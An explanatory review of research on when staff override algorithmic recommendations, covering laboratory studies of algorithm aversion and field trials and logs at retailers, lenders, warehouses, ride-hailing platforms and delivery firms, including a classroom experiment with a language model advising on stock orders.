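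People may not know their own habits well either. The final positions of the aircraft showed that seven controllers had consistently made aircraft A pass behind aircraft B. In the questionnaire afterwards, none of the 14 said they would choose this arrangement. A computer that copies what controllers do may therefore still offer them something they say they don't want.

The researchers also tested for prejudice against machines. Five experienced controllers saw suggestions that the instructions attributed either to a controller or to automation. They accepted 19 out of 20, which left almost no room for a difference. In a questionnaire, they rated the same solutions as safer and more like their own when these were attributed to a controller. That hints at some bias, but the group was tiny and the bias did not affect what they accepted.

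The nine trainees found one of the two displays easier to understand, but they accepted suggestions equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 matching suggestions and 12 of 18 others. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) also reports no significant effect of the display among nine trainees using two displays. It appears to describe the same experiment, so it adds little independent support.

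Rejection is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because some part of any override rate may come from ordinary variation in a person's own choices. An employer could estimate that part by giving staff the same case twice, some weeks apart. Acceptance has a similar weakness as evidence of trust, since two of the controllers in the source experiment agreed that they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with.

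### One weight for every case

Average weight on advice can also hide whether people give the machine more weight when they should. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong have studied people who give the machine's forecast a fixed weight, whether or not they have information the machine lacks.

In an invented example, a planner always orders halfway between the software's forecast and her own. One week the software forecasts sales of 100 units and she has a hunch that they will be 120. She orders 110, sells 100 and has ten left over. The next week she knows about a street festival that is not in the software's inputs. The software forecasts 100 again, she forecasts 200, and customers want 200. She orders 150 and misses 50 sales. By always averaging, she gives too much weight to her hunch in the first week and too little to her knowledge of the festival in the second.

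If a manager told her to trust the software more, she would make less of the first mistake and more of the second. Telling her to trust it less would do the reverse. She needs to vary the weight she gives its advice, which means knowing what the software has already taken into account. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mentions algorithmic transparency, which Balakrishnan and colleagues have also studied, among the ways to improve how people and algorithms work together.

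### Whether people and machines do better together

In a meta-analysis that pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, Grove and colleagues (2000) found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 per cent on average. Baek and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that teams of a person and a machine frequently fail to outperform the better of the two working alone.

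The better of the person and the machine working alone is a demanding standard for the team. If the machine is better, a person can improve a great deal with its help and the team can still do worse than the machine alone, because the remaining overrides do more harm than good. If the person is better, the team falls short when she abandons good decisions to follow the machine's advice. A team can therefore miss the standard because people override the machine too often or too rarely.

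Baek and colleagues report an exception, in an experiment on ordering stock with help from a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. In a classroom, 69 participants each played three games based on real sales data, ordering a product over several periods without knowing future demand. Some orders arrived late and some never arrived. In one version, participants saw the order that a standard stock formula recommended and then made their own decision. In another, the recommendation came from a language model that had seen the formula's answer and could recommend a different order, and participants also read its reasoning. In the third, the language model placed the orders and participants could only give it general guidance every four periods.

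| Who decided | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Participant, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Formula and language model, no human | 0.482 |
| Participant, advised by the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a participant's guidance | 0.464 |

Participants with the final say did better than the system advising them, whether it was a formula or a language model. They could read product descriptions and calendar dates, which the formula didn't use, and they added 0.090 to its score. They added 0.052 to the score of the language model, which had access to the same text. This is consistent with part of their advantage over the formula coming from information it didn't use. They also noticed some things the language model missed, such as orders that were never going to arrive. Participants who could only offer guidance did not measurably improve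 the score.

The classroom games may have made the participants look somewhat better than they were. The formula scored 0.376 in these three games, against 0.445 across the 1,320 test cases the researchers drew on for their wider comparison, so the games were harder than usual for it and left more to correct. The experiment also had no group that ordered without a recommendation, so it can't show how the participants would have done without the machine.

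Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model rather than an experiment to study what happens as such systems improve. In the model, workers decide how much effort to put into each project according to how capable they think the AI is. If they underestimate it, output still rises as the AI improves, but slowly. If they overestimate it, they can cut their effort so much that a better AI leads to worse results. On these assumptions, a firm that overcomes its staff's reluctance by overselling the system could end up worse off than if it had left them sceptical.

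### What students and online workers leave out

The experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* gave participants the same information as the model. This was a sensible way to isolate their attitude to algorithms, but it removed the best reason for overriding one, which is having information the model lacks, such as news of a street festival. Participants could improve on the model only by luck or by using the same facts better. The results show that people reject a superior model in these conditions, but not what share of a working planner's overrides is needless.

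The participants also had very little skill at the task. If the business school applicants were spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who answered "50" every time would have missed by 25 percentiles on average, while the participants missed by about 27. An experienced admissions officer might do better and so have more reason to prefer her own judgement, or she might only be more confident.

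The little evidence on experienced people points towards the second possibility. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals on four tasks, including forecasts about Brexit and international sanctions. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. They ignored more of the algorithmic advice than the online participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a similar result from 1986, in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse.

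That comparison needs caution because the professionals were older and almost all men, so they differed from the online group in more than experience. There were only three forecasts. In one, about sanctions after a cyber attack, the advice put the chance at 12 per cent and the event then happened, so professionals who ignored the advice were right to do so. Experts can also rely too much on advice. Qi and Wang cite research in which incorrect AI output led radiologists away from diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

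These experiments also leave out long-term experience, since most participants used a model for less than an hour. A store manager may use one for years and learn that its forecasts are poor in December but reliable in March, which no one could learn in a session with 20 forecasts.

The participants also didn't have to answer for their decisions. The national security professionals competed for entries in a raffle for an iPad, and the business school forecasters could lose ten dollars at most. The experiments therefore can't show how much fear of blame changes how staff use a model's advice.

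## Randomised trials in warehouses, shops and lending

A few firms have let researchers test overrides on their own staff, stock and customers, so these trials include the experience and private information that laboratory tasks leave out. Suppose a retailer's software recommends dropping a slow-selling product from 200 shops and the buyer refuses. If the firm keeps the product everywhere, it can't learn what dropping it would have done. If it keeps the product in 100 shops picked at random and drops it from the other 100, it can compare the results. Over enough products and shops, the two groups should differ only in whose decision the firm carried out, so the gap in profit shows what the buyer's overrides are worth.

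This solves only part of the problem of unseen outcomes. The gap is an average over many overrides and doesn't show whether any particular one was needless. The firm can calculate separate averages only for categories it can identify in its data, such as new and old products. Decisions in one group can also affect results in the other. If the software's price for one pair of boots sends shoppers to a similar pair at the manager's price, the results for both will be misleading. Researchers can limit this by assigning similar products to the same group.

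### Blocking overrides at random

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a US retailer of replacement car parts. Its software used car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The buyers who choose the stock rejected more than half of its recommendations. For 12 months, and for more than 30,000 products, the retailer ignored their vetoes in a randomly selected group of stores and followed them in others. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the stores where it followed the vetoes were 5.77 per cent less profitable.

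The result was the opposite for parts at the growth stage, where the buyers' vetoes raised profitability by more than 23 per cent. The software did better on mature and declining products. A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from, but manufacturers know which parts are selling before independent retailers do, because dealerships order parts from them for repairs under warranty. The researchers learned from interviews that buyers and suppliers often exchanged this kind of information.

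New products are a small part of the business, though. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report a later trial at a spare parts chain, which examined whether merchants should be able to change a forecast's inputs. They classed only 521 of the trial's 17,476 products, or 3 per cent, as growth-stage. If new products also brought in 3 per cent of profit at the first retailer, a 23 per cent gain on them would add only about 0.7 per cent to total profit. Most of the benefit would then come from ignoring the other vetoes.

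The buyers could override the software only by keeping a product it wanted to remove. A buyer who likes full shelves would therefore leave the same record as one with a tip from a supplier. The difference between new and old products makes private information a convincing explanation for some of the vetoes, and also gives the retailer a rule it could apply in advance.

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets each product's discount in each country, and category managers can replace it with a deeper one. These overrides covered about 7 per cent of daily prices and brought in 15 per cent of revenue but only 7 per cent of profit. Managers may have cut the prices of products that were already selling poorly, so the lower share of profit doesn't prove that their prices were bad. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, used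 two trials to separate the effect of the override from the choice of product.

In both trials, the company let managers propose discounts as usual but blocked them for a randomly chosen group of products, which kept the algorithm's price. The first trial lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and the managers didn't know about it. To limit the risk, the researchers included only the worse half of the proposed overrides, ranked by the company's forecasts of the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. The second trial lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and included overrides of every predicted quality.

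| Overrides blocked | Change in profit on those products | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: worse half | +237% | No |
| Second trial: all | −13% | Yes |
| Second trial: worse half | +11% | Yes |
| Second trial: better half | −32% | No |

The 237 per cent gain was on a small sum, because part of the sample was making a loss at the managers' prices. Blocking the overrides raised prices by about a third and cut the number of sales by 65 per cent, but the remaining sales earned far more. The second trial covered the same kind of poorly ranked override and found a gain of only 11 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence against these overrides is therefore weaker than the first trial alone would suggest. There is stronger evidence for keeping the better-ranked overrides, because blocking them clearly lost money.

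The researchers think much of the harm came from managers always proposing the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could set a different one in each. Zalando limits how far the algorithm can move a price in a week, to protect itself against forecasting errors, but managers can exceed the limit. The researchers suggest that some overrides helped because they made price cuts that were supported by the company's own forecasts but blocked by this limit. They recommend using the forecasts to screen overrides. Relaxing the limits where forecasts are reliable might achieve some of the same gain without a manager.

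A manager who cuts a price clears stock sooner, and two weeks was too short for either trial to show what happened to coats that stayed unsold at the higher price until the end of the season.

### Predicting which boxes packers will reject

Blocking overrides assumes that staff are the source of the error. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, tried changing its warehouse software's instructions instead. The software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order, aiming to fill each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Packers typically took a larger box, which increased packing time, material costs and environmental impact.

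The researchers propose two reasons why workers deviate from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might notice that a padded coat squashes flat and use a smaller box than the software expected. In a "complexity deviation", the worker dislikes the prescribed solution, can't carry it out precisely or chooses not to. The same packer might give up on a box that holds everything only if a toaster goes in first, on its side. The software is right that everything fits, but its instruction is still poor if most people can't follow it quickly.

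The new algorithm works in two steps:

1. It uses machine learning to predict for which packages workers are most likely to switch to a larger box.
2. It changes the instructions for those "targeted" packages in advance, so that the worker never receives the original prescription.

The company then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Workers switched to a larger box for 29.5 per cent of the targeted packages with the old algorithm and 23.8 per cent with the new one. The old algorithm's rate was about five times the overall rate of deviation, so the targeting had picked out packages that workers were especially likely to switch. The new algorithm also cut the average packing time for targeted packages by 4.5 per cent. According to the university's Olin Blog, it could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

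Packing time is the more informative of the two results. If the software prescribes the larger box a worker would have taken anyway, there is one fewer override in the log, but the package is the same. The time saved is a real gain, and may come from workers no longer trying the small box first.

The adjustment also wastes some cardboard. Even among the targeted packages, workers had kept to the prescribed box about seven times in ten. If the software gave all of these packages a larger box, and this prevented every switch, it would use unnecessary cardboard on those seven to save time on the other three. That would save money overall only if a switch cost more than about 2.4 times as much as the extra cardboard in a larger box. This is the same threshold as in the theory of override rates, but here it applies to the software changing its own instructions.

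Sun and colleagues cut switching by about a fifth without trying to increase trust in the software. A firm that took the 29.5 per cent switching rate as a sign of distrust might have spent the money on training instead.

### Advice that staff could ignore

Kohei Kawaguchi also introduced algorithmic advice at a company that runs drinks vending machines in Tokyo, and recorded whether workers followed it. According to a summary published by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023), the algorithm automated experiments with the choice of drinks in each machine. Workers were unwilling to follow the advice, even though the company rewarded them for higher sales. The main reason they gave was the extra work (HKUST, 2022).

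Paying workers for sales did not bring their choices into line with the algorithm's, perhaps because they had to change the drinks themselves. Another possible reason is that an algorithm sometimes has to recommend a drink that may sell badly in order to learn what sells. The worker then risks losing part of that month's bonus for knowledge the company keeps for years. Kawaguchi found that workers were more willing to follow the algorithm when it included their own sales forecasts. This resembles the laboratory finding that people accept a model more readily if they have some say in its output, but their forecasts may also have improved the advice, since the workers knew their machines.

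*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* examines store managers who could override software that recommended when to order stock and how much. They repeatedly delayed orders it recommended and ordered early when it recommended nothing. When they accepted a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity. Fear of empty shelves would explain the larger quantities and early orders but not the delays, so they probably had more than one motive.

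The managers also departed from the software's recommendations at the wrong times. Their departures did the most harm when the recommendations were most precise, and they complied more when the recommendations were least precise and their own discretion would have been most valuable. The researchers call this a "compliance trap". They think managers accept help when demand is hard to predict and rely on themselves when it is easy, but demand that is easy for a manager to predict is usually easy for the software too.

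In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled how each salesperson at a metals retailer set prices, then showed that person the model's price for a new order and let them adjust their own. According to Huelden and colleagues, this increased profit. A model of a person contains no information that the person lacks, but it applies the same policy every time, which people often don't, as the air traffic controllers showed. The related thesis, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, finds that the model usually sets better prices, but that human judgement is better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

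### Giving lenders a slider

In most of these trials, staff could already override the machine. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when departing from its recommendations becomes easier. The lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later, known as trade credit. The company Credit2B used a neural network to score how likely each customer was to pay on time, and recommended a credit limit. Many of the suppliers' staff needed Credit2B's report to get a loan approved, and their employers restricted how far they could depart from it.

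At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders a slider that moved the recommended limit up or down. The adjusted limit appeared in the report, so a lender could depart from the model and still have the right paperwork. An email, a webinar and an on-screen message told these lenders to use the slider if they had private information about a customer. The other lenders saw no change. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

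Credit2B's system did not record the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred its use from the loans. Before the trial, the average loan differed from the recommended limit by about 51 per cent. Afterwards, the gap grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Total lending did not grow detectably. The lenders made many small cuts and fewer large increases.

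Dislike of the model doesn't seem to explain why the lenders overrode it. In a survey before the trial, they rated its scores at 7.2 out of 10 on average, though only 14 per cent replied. Some respondents thought the model was excellent for established companies but weaker for businesses they knew personally. Of the lenders given the slider, 99 per cent then departed further from the model's recommendations.

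The lenders' adjustments improved the portfolio on average. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13 per cent more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. Scores from Experian, a separate credit agency, rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale for customers of the lenders with the slider. Nearly all the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. The lenders with the slider did no better than the others on listed companies or on private ones that were on social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was already picking up information from such sources, which left the lenders less to add.

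For customers with an above-average number of competing lenders, the slider made payment worse and lowered Experian scores by 1.2 points relative to the control group. These overrides were bad if judged only by late payments, but the lenders were also selling goods to these customers, and orders grew by 68 per cent more among lenders with the slider. The researchers suggest that the lenders accepted more risk to win sales, while the model predicted only late payment. If so, this was an objective mismatch, and the lenders' objective was arguably closer to the firm's.

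The sales figure needs caution. A rise of that size in two months is hard to reconcile with total lending that didn't detectably grow, because sales in this business come with loans. The order data also came partly from customers' projections. The researchers couldn't break the data down by customer, so they can't show that the extra orders came from the customers whose limits rose.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a trial in which a large car lender randomly used either its human underwriting process or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. The underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was larger near the thresholds where an underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

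In the other trial, loan officers still made the final decisions. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that their decisions were more accurate and fairer when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Tian Lu, who describes the trial in the article, recommends some scepticism. The car parts retailer's buyers, however, were sceptical of more than half of the software's recommendations and lowered profits. Scepticism that makes people examine each case more closely is evidently different from habitually rejecting recommendations.

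### When discretion paid

| Trial | Staff did better | Staff did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Car parts | New products | Mature and declining products |
| Zalando prices | Overrides that forecasts ranked in the better half | Some of those in the worse half |
| Trade credit | Private firms with no social media accounts | Customers with many lenders (credit risk only) |
| Metals pricing | Uncommon products, unfamiliar clients | Most other sales |
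| Car loans | No group of loans | Risky and complex loans |

People mostly helped where the software had little data, but the car loans show that a lack of data isn't enough for people to help. Complex loans should be hard for a model too, yet the algorithm still beat the underwriters on them. The buyers and trade creditors got their own information by talking to suppliers and customers, while an underwriter who works mainly from the application may have little information that the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern in a small-business lender's records, though without random assignment. Loan officers added more to profit when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests interfered.

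Discretion over who does which work may differ from discretion over prices or stock. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points, which suggests that the managers took account of something the algorithm missed. The trial also gave some cases a suggested completion date, which raised timely completion by about 4 points, almost as large an effect as that of the managers' judgement.

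Staff in Alibaba's warehouses and those who worked on Tokyo's vending machines departed from the software partly because its instructions were hard to carry out, so whether they knew more than the software may not have been the main question. In such a workplace, a firm whose only trial blocked overrides might find that overrides were costly and forbid them, when it would have been cheaper to give instructions that people could follow.

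### One firm at a time

Each trial took place in one organisation or on one platform, and most were short. The car parts trial lasted a year, but Zalando's lasted about two weeks each and the trade credit trial measured two months of results. Short trials in which managers don't know the company is ignoring their decisions can't show how they would behave once they found out. A buyer who learned that her vetoes no longer counted might stop talking to suppliers, and the company would lose the information that made some of her vetoes valuable.

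Some of the researchers also had ties to the companies. Three of the four people who wrote the Zalando paper worked at Zalando, one of Sun's co-authors worked for Alibaba's logistics arm, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Firms can decline to publish trials that embarrass them, so the published trials probably come from firms with better software or data than most. Still, not all the published results favour the software. Zalando's second trial found no overall gain from blocking its managers.

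The findings about which overrides helped are less certain than the overall averages, because comparing enough groups will eventually produce a difference by chance. Costello and colleagues did not register their comparisons in advance, but chose them from earlier theories of lending. A separate machine-learning method identified similar groups of customers as those for whom the lenders departed furthest from the model. This supports the account of where lenders used their discretion, but doesn't independently confirm that using it helped there.

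Which overrides are useful and which are harmful can also change. The trade credit model already matched the lenders on companies active on social media. Software that could read a buyer's correspondence with suppliers might similarly reduce the advantage that car parts buyers had with new products in 2020. A firm that used one old trial to decide which overrides to allow could keep allowing some that no longer improved on its software's decisions.

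## Drivers, store managers and planners who depart from the software

Few firms run trials like those at Zalando or the car parts retailer, but many record what their software recommended and what staff did. These logs can span months or years and cover far more decisions than most experiments. They also show the choices of people whose pay and customers depend on the results.

The main weakness of logs is that staff choose which decisions to override. If a planner changes the sales forecast only in weeks with a promotion, when sales are hardest to predict, her forecasts may miss by more in those weeks than the software's do in ordinary weeks, even if every change was an improvement. Logs also often lack the reason for an override, so researchers have to infer it from the circumstances in which overrides are common. Some logs don't contain the software's recommendation.

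### Ride-hailing drivers

Some ride-hailing companies advise idle drivers to move to places where they are more likely to find passengers. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used task records and driver surveys to study the introduction of such a system on a large Asian platform in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place at that hour, or with what other drivers were doing.

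The system's goal was efficiency across the whole platform, which isn't always in each driver's interest. Suppose a driver is waiting at a station with more cars than passengers, where she can expect a fare in 10 minutes. The system advises her to go to a suburb 15 minutes away that has passengers but no cars. If she goes and finds a fare within 2 minutes, the platform serves a passenger it would have lost, and the station still has enough cars. But she has spent 17 minutes without pay instead of 10, and has paid for the fuel. Unless the suburban fare is better or the platform compensates her, she should ignore the advice, even if the demand forecast is accurate.

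A driver's experience of a place is harder to interpret. She may have information the platform lacks, such as when a hospital's night shift ends. But the platform probably has records of every driver's trips there, including hers, so its algorithm may already account for her three bad evenings in the suburb along with thousands of other trips. In that case she is giving too much weight to a small sample. Her experience does have the advantage of reflecting her own earnings, whereas the algorithm has a different goal.

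Liu and colleagues found that drivers imitated one another especially when they were uncertain. They probably treated other drivers' movements as evidence of demand, since drivers who only wanted to avoid competition would have little reason to go where a queue would soon form. Drivers copied less, and adopted the algorithm more, when they had more experience or when its advice had turned out well. A driver who ignores the advice from the start may never see it turn out well, much like the doctor who learns only from the biopsies she orders.

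Drivers' opinions of the software also depend on what they want from the job. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, cite research by Cameron on Uber and Lyft drivers. Drivers who focused on pleasing customers said the algorithm that matched them with passengers worked very well, although they didn't know how it worked. Those who focused on efficiency most commonly believed it was flawed and skewed.

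### Delivery crews and the planned order of stops

*Learning from Route Plan Delivery for Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018) compares the order in which a soft drinks company's crews visited customers with the planned order, using a year of company records.

| | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | 7,644 | 47,881 |
| Routes that departed from the planned order | 45.8% | 79.8% |
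| Extra distance on those routes | 12.1% | 1.7% |

American crews departed from the plan far more often, but Mexican crews added more distance when they departed from it. Averaged over all routes, including those that followed the plan, departures added about 5.5 per cent to the distance in Mexico and 1.4 per cent in the US. A head office that looked only at override rates would have expected the larger increase in the US.

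The rate also depends on whether one counts routes or the segments between stops. Across both countries, crews departed from the plan somewhere on 75 per cent of routes, but on those routes they did so on only 55 per cent of segments. Averaged over all routes, they departed from the plan on about 42 per cent of segments. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul quote the 75 per cent as a share of deliveries, which overstates how often crews departed from the plan.

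Li and Phillips conclude that the departures added no economic value. They judged this by distance, measured in straight lines between stops to exclude the driver's choice of streets. But a crew that drives further to reach a shop before its busy period may still save time, which distance alone doesn't measure. The two most useful predictors of whether a crew would depart from the plan were the number of postcode areas on the route and the location of its centre. Using such information, the researchers predicted departures correctly for 84 per cent of American routes, only a little better than the 80 per cent from always predicting a departure. In Mexico they managed 71 per cent, against 54 per cent from always predicting that the crew would follow the plan. The importance of location suggests that some departures were related to particular places, though it doesn't show what the crews knew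 about them.

### Couriers in Shanghai

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul studied six months of parcel deliveries by 1,733 couriers in Shanghai. They didn't know what navigation software the couriers had, so they calculated the recommendations themselves. They trained a model to predict travel times by place, day and hour, then solved the travelling salesman problem to find the quickest order for visiting all the remaining stops. Whenever a courier chose a different stop, they recalculated the best route from there. The couriers may never have seen the computed routes, so a mismatch in this study is not necessarily an override.

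Couriers went to the next stop the software had computed 47 per cent of the time. The share was 65 per cent when two parcels remained and less than 30 per cent when 14 or more remained (picking one of 14 stops at random would match about 7 per cent of the time). Couriers strongly preferred nearby stops. Once the computed stop was about 37 per cent further away than another, in both distance and time, they were more likely to choose the nearer one. The preference for nearby stops was stronger in the evening rush hour and when many parcels remained.

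The researchers interpret this as a preference for quick wins. They cite a similar finding among radiologists, who departed from their assigned order to do faster tasks first and became less productive. They also tested whether the couriers were minimising distance instead of time, perhaps to save fuel. Recalculating the best routes by distance gave similar results, so this goal doesn't explain the pattern.

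The couriers' routes had a median predicted time 54 per cent longer than the computed best. The median route then took 51 per cent longer than its own prediction, and the researchers found no correlation between how far a route departed from the optimum and how its actual time compared with its prediction. If couriers had chosen slower routes to avoid traffic jams that the model couldn't foresee, the routes furthest from the optimum should have gone better than predicted.

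This is good evidence that better knowledge of traffic is not the main explanation, but the 54 per cent is probably too high. The computed route was chosen for having the lowest predicted time among a great many possible orders, so some of its predictions are probably too low. Nobody drove it, so its real time is unknown. The predictions were also poor for short hops. Leaving out routes with any hop under 100 metres reduced the gap between actual and predicted time from 51 to 37 per cent.

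The test can't detect what couriers know about recipients either. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul note that couriers may avoid streets near schools in the morning, or visit offices when people are there to accept parcels. Reaching an office before it closes lets a courier complete the delivery but doesn't make the drive faster, and the data contain nothing about customers.

Experience made less difference than the averages suggest. The median predicted excess was 54 per cent for couriers who had worked more than 11 days and 55 per cent for the others. The groups differed mainly in the worst 1 per cent of each group's routes, where predicted times were at least 8.6 times the optimum for newer couriers and at least 4.4 times for experienced ones.

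Local knowledge and self-interest can also lead to the same action. The researchers cite work by Arora and colleagues on drivers who marked deliveries as failed without attempting them. Drivers did this more often at addresses where earlier attempts had failed and for customers who were unlikely to complain, though only the earlier failures are relevant information.

### What drivers know that the route plan leaves out

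In 2021, Amazon held a public competition to learn from its drivers' choices. It released 9,184 routes that its drivers had completed in five American cities in 2018, and asked entrants to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit the stops. Wu, Song and colleagues (2022), a team of entrants from Amazon's cloud computing business, describe the goal as narrowing the gap between conventional route optimisation and real deliveries.

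One reason for that gap may be that software that minimises travel time deals with less than half of the driver's day. In *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), the average route in the main set of 6,112 took 8.1 hours, of which drivers spent 3.6 travelling between stops and 4.5 serving them. A driver might go slightly out of her way to park where she can serve several addresses on foot, which would lengthen travel time and shorten service time.

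These data can't show how often Amazon's drivers overrode their instructions, because they include the order of stops the drivers followed but not the one the company had planned. They also can't show whether the drivers' order was better. Amazon rated each route high, medium or low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. It scored entrants against high-rated routes only, so an entrant who found a better order than the driver's would have lost marks for it.

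One courier in *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), an interview study in China, complained that the route planner considered only distance and treated a railway line as easy to cross, when crossing it required a long detour. Couriers could choose the order of their deliveries, but some tended to follow the planner's order to avoid missing deadlines, so their compliance may reflect the deadlines more than their opinion of the planner.

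### Freight dispatchers and transport planners

In long-distance haulage, dispatchers decide which driver takes which load. In *Implementing real-time optimization models*, Powell, Marar and colleagues (2002) introduced a model that recommended these assignments at an American trucking company. They compared its recommendations with six months of dispatchers' decisions. The biggest obstacle was that the model lacked information dispatchers kept in their heads. A dispatcher might know, for example, that a driver had promised to be home for a birthday.

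The researchers nevertheless concluded that the company would have done significantly better if the dispatchers had used the model more. These findings are compatible, since a dispatcher may have decisive information about one load in ten but depart from the model on three. But nobody carried out the assignments that the dispatchers rejected, so the value of those assignments can only be estimated from recorded data. A fact missing from the model, such as the driver's missed birthday, may also have been missing from the estimate.

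*Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) describes a log transport operation where planners spent one to two hours a day adjusting the software's routes to follow informal conventions that it didn't include. These daily corrections are a strong sign that the software is missing something, since planners who merely distrusted it would have no reason to apply the same conventions each time. But some of the conventions may be habits that nobody has questioned for years.

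### Supermarket managers who order early

Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied five stores of a supermarket chain, covering 19,417 combinations of product and store. Managers could change the orders that the chain's software recommended, and they consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones.

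Store managers appear to have moved orders between days because the software ignored the work of getting goods from the delivery lorry to the shelf. Suppose it recommends 300 cases for Saturday and 100 for Tuesday, and staff can shelve 200 a day without overtime. A manager who moves 100 cases to Tuesday keeps the extra stock in the shop for four days but avoids the overtime. The software counts the cost of the stock but not the overtime, so by its measure the change looks like a mistake. The log also records two overrides, one raising Tuesday's order and one cutting Saturday's, although the manager made one decision and may fully agree with the sales forecast.

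A regular shift in one direction, like the shop manager's daily increase to her bread order, probably has more to do with mismatched objectives or a cost the software leaves out than with something only the staff know. In this case the chain would presumably want its software to count the overtime too.

That distinguishes these managers from those in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, who moved orders in both directions. Both groups changed their software's orders, so an override rate would not have shown the difference. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite research by Caro and de Tejada Cuenca in which pricing managers followed recommended markdowns more often when they thought stock was scarce, which suggests that they too were pursuing a different target from the software's.

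### Planners who adjust forecasts

When a planner changes a software forecast, researchers can usually still compare both figures with actual sales, so they can measure whether the change improved accuracy without running an experiment. If the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units, the planner changes this to 1,200 and customers buy 1,100, each forecast missed by 100 units. The comparison is unreliable when the forecast affects sales, for instance when a planner's low figure leaves the shelves empty.

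Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined supply-chain companies where planners adjusted a computer's forecasts, supposedly to allow for exceptional circumstances. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

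The effect of size makes sense if planners make large changes when they know something specific. A planner who hears about a promotion might raise a forecast from 1,000 to 1,600. If sales reach 1,500, she has cut the error from 500 to 100. Raising 1,000 to 1,030 because it feels low also takes time, but can remove at most 30 units of error. These small changes resemble those of the laboratory participants who altered most of a model's forecasts by a percentile or two, apparently because they wanted some say in the result.

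Fildes and colleagues attribute the weakness of upward adjustments to optimism, but planners may instead be raising forecasts deliberately. If the warehouse orders stock according to the forecast, a planner who gets blamed for shortages may raise the figure to create a reserve. Her forecast would be less accurate, but the stock level might still suit the company. Showing planners their past errors might correct optimism but would do nothing about a deliberate reserve. One way to tell the two apart is to ask planners for their honest forecast and the quantity they want to order as separate figures.

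Whether planners' changes help also depends on the quality of the original forecast. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a 2006 working paper by the same researchers, says that companies most commonly used a simple statistical method based on a single series of data, such as the product's past sales. Such a method cannot anticipate a new promotion. Machine-learning forecasts can include promotions and prices, so planners have fewer exceptional facts to add. If planners kept making small, hopeful changes out of habit, their adjustments could make forecasts worse on average even though their judgement was no worse.

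### Building departures into the software

Across these settings, people often departed from the software where it left out a cost, such as shelving work, or a fact, such as a railway line. An obvious response is to add what is missing, as Alibaba did when it changed its packing instructions for the boxes that workers were likely to reject. Van Donselaar and colleagues used the managers' behaviour to design a better ordering method. The log transport researchers built a system that learns the planners' conventions from data and shows them both the original plan and one that follows those conventions. Before the system goes into use, someone has to choose how much efficiency it gives up to follow them.

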